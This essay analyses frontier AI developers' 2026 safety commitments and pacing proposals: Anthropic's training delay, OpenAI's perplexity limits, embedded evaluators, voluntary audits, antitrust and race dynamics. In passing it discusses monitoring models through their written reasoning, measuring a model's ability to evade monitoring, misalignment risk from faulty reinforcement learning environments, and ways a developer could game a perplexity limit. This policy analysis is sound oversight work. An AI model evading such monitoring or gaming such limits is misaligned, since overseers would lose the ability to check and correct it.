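The critics have a good point about competition. A promise to stop even if others continue matters only when stopping means giving something up, and a developer gives up the most when competitors are close. Anthropic could foresee this in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of it. The lack of regulation is a better reason for dropping the promise, since Anthropic could not control what governments did. But Anthropic could have kept the promise and added a narrow exception, with an outsider deciding when it applied.

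In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run, though no rule required it to. But a rival deciding in October whether to slow down couldn't have counted on the delay.

### Who decides that a rival is ahead

OpenAI's clause depends on a rival releasing a system, which is a public event. Outsiders can test that system and dispute OpenAI's view of its safeguards. It is much harder to check whether a rival is "blazing ahead", because the phrase may refer to models that only the rival's staff have used. In both cases, the company that would benefit from a looser rule also judges whether the rival's conduct justifies loosening it.

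Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that misjudges the progress of an unreleased model by two months could easily be wrong about who is leading. Its staff will hear rumours and lose job candidates to competitors, which may alarm them but is poor evidence for abandoning a safety rule.

An independent body with access to several companies could do better by examining each company's best unreleased model and announcing only whether any two were within, say, three months of each other. The companies would learn what they needed for the rule without learning their competitors' methods. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But companies would have to let the evaluators compare what they saw at different companies, and a company with secrets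 would want to forbid that.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance, while keeping export controls on China. The steps need not happen in strict order.

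Two months later Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, which address some of the criticism of the draft bill that leaked in October.

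The first three principles would produce evidence. The law would need to connect that evidence to the restrictions on developers, namely the speed limit and pacing. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but this wait would end on schedule even if evaluators had found something alarming on the last day. A better rule would require the developer to wait at least 60 days, and longer if necessary, until the evaluators were satisfied. Amodei's September essay supports something like this, since it defines pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and having third parties confirm it.

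An equal wait for every American company would roughly preserve their order, which benefits whichever company is leading when the wait begins. Anthropic would also have less to change than its competitors, because it already gives evaluators access and already waits, though for less time. Chinese companies would gain some time on all the American ones.

Anthropic's delayed training run has a similar weakness. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay. Outsiders can see how long the delay is, but that doesn't tell them whether Anthropic met the higher standard,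 or what it would have done if it hadn't by January.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both can be right. The delay set the company back against its competitors by more than it postponed dangerous capabilities, and its American competitors benefited most.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

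OpenAI's proposal starts with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by this measure, and presents OpenAI's own figures alongside the argument.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ to the one that came second, and so on for *N* tokens, then:

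log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because it measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

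OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

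Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes common limits that developers would not cross until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. This proposal comes closer to a binding rule than a fixed delay does, because it specifies what researchers must achieve before development continues. OpenAI and its competitors would still have to choose the limit, the milestone and who judges whether it has been met.

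The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of text. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which it released almost three years later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores for general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), report these results:

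| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

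Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being nearly as useful. They still consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and think a limit would do good as part of a larger scheme.

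Comparisons between companies are difficult even if nobody cheats. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of their negative log probabilities is 70. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that divides it into 125 has a log-perplexity of 0.56 and appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. A limit per token would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. A neutral body would also have to keep the test text secret so that no company could train on it.

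Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own, and Kaplan did so twelve days after Pachocki. Zarkesh had feared that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to any such proposal. Kaplan did raise reasonable objections, but also suggested adding measures of each model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

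With several measures, a developer could agree to stop at whichever limit it reached first. GPT-4.5 would then have reached the limit on loss, and o3 the limit on capability. More measures would leave fewer ways around the rule but give the companies more to disagree about. The companies would also have to set each limit without knowing which abilities appear there. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

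### Evaluators inside the companies, and auditors

A company that reports its own perplexity can make a mistake or lie, so any shared limit needs someone other than the company to check the figures. Amodei would give this job to embedded evaluators, who would also check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. An evaluator who can watch a training run might notice a faulty reinforcement learning environment months before a test of the finished model revealed the damage.

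Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can do only what the company allows. Supervisors can also come to see things as the banks do. After the financial crisis of 2008, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

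Embedded evaluators also can't tell a company what to do with their findings. They would be more useful if a rule required them to determine something specific, such as whether a model had crossed a limit, and if the company could not remove them for an unwelcome answer. Large companies could cope with the disruption of hosting evaluators more easily than small ones. The few organisations with enough expertise to do the evaluations would gain influence, and would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that admitted them.

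The White House has so far obtained a weaker form of outside checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September 2026 agreement, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as a voluntary one on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

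Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If each company sets its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company fully complied with weak rules, which would favour the company with the lowest standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair, because the company being examined chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to common accounting standards and can lose their licence.

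### Competition law

Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help slow AI are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train a larger model before June, a court might treat that as such an agreement.

Safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do careless work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and left that argument to Congress. An agreement to slow AI differs in some ways, since the companies could point to a specific danger and would still compete on everything else,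 but they would have good reason to worry about a legal challenge.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that laboratories could adopt "individually", which looks less like an agreement between them. If they settled the limits together beforehand, however, a court could still find that they had an agreement. The Justice Department could say that it would not sue, but customers still could. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could impose the limits itself so that companies would not need an agreement.

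The companies can ask Congress for either, so an executive who says that competition law prevents an agreement should be able to say what exemption the company has requested. If it has requested none, the law is still a real obstacle, but it also gives the company a convenient reason not to reach an agreement.

### Whether restraint only hands over the lead

Many people in the industry think that no agreement will come in time, and that if one company slows down alone, another will take its place. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested no single AI company can slow development without help from regulators. An agreement would have to include every developer able to reach the frontier, and inspectors would find little trace of better algorithms. The Trump administration wants to win a race with China. A company that holds back loses customers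 and researchers, and with them the money and influence it might have used for safety. On this view, Anthropic's decision in February was honest, because the company stopped promising something it would have been wrong to do.

That argument is weaker if the company that would take the lead is almost as careful. Suppose Anthropic's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and OpenAI's 12%, and that whichever comes first determines the outcome. If a delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, the change of leader adds 0.4 points of risk. The delay is worthwhile if the safety work done in that time removes more than 0.4 points. If the likely new leader's system carried a 60% risk instead, the same delay would add 10 points, and Anthropic would probably be right to continue. A company can't tell which case it is in without estimating how careful its nearest rival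 is.

A short delay also doesn't give China the lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is in that range, a six-week delay uses up less than a quarter of it, even if every American company delays. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. The two governments have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It falls far short of a joint limit, but it gives them some practice in exchanging information.

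In autumn 2026, OpenAI published figures that it would have preferred to keep from its rivals, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. This is some evidence that competitors will reciprocate, which could matter because in several of the game models described earlier, each side's restraint depends on what it expects from the other. But a company gives up much less by publishing a graph than by stopping a training run, and no company has yet accepted a common limit.

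A developer that doubts the others will agree can make its promise conditional. Anthropic could announce that it will not cross a stated limit if OpenAI and Google accept the same limit by a certain date and let evaluators check. If they refused, Anthropic could go ahead. The offer should be public and also addressed to the government, partly because of competition law. It could include an exception for China, allowing all the companies to resume if CAISI found that a Chinese model had come within three months of the limit. Like OpenAI's 2025 clause, this exception would make a company's caution depend on its rivals, but an outsider would decide when it applied.
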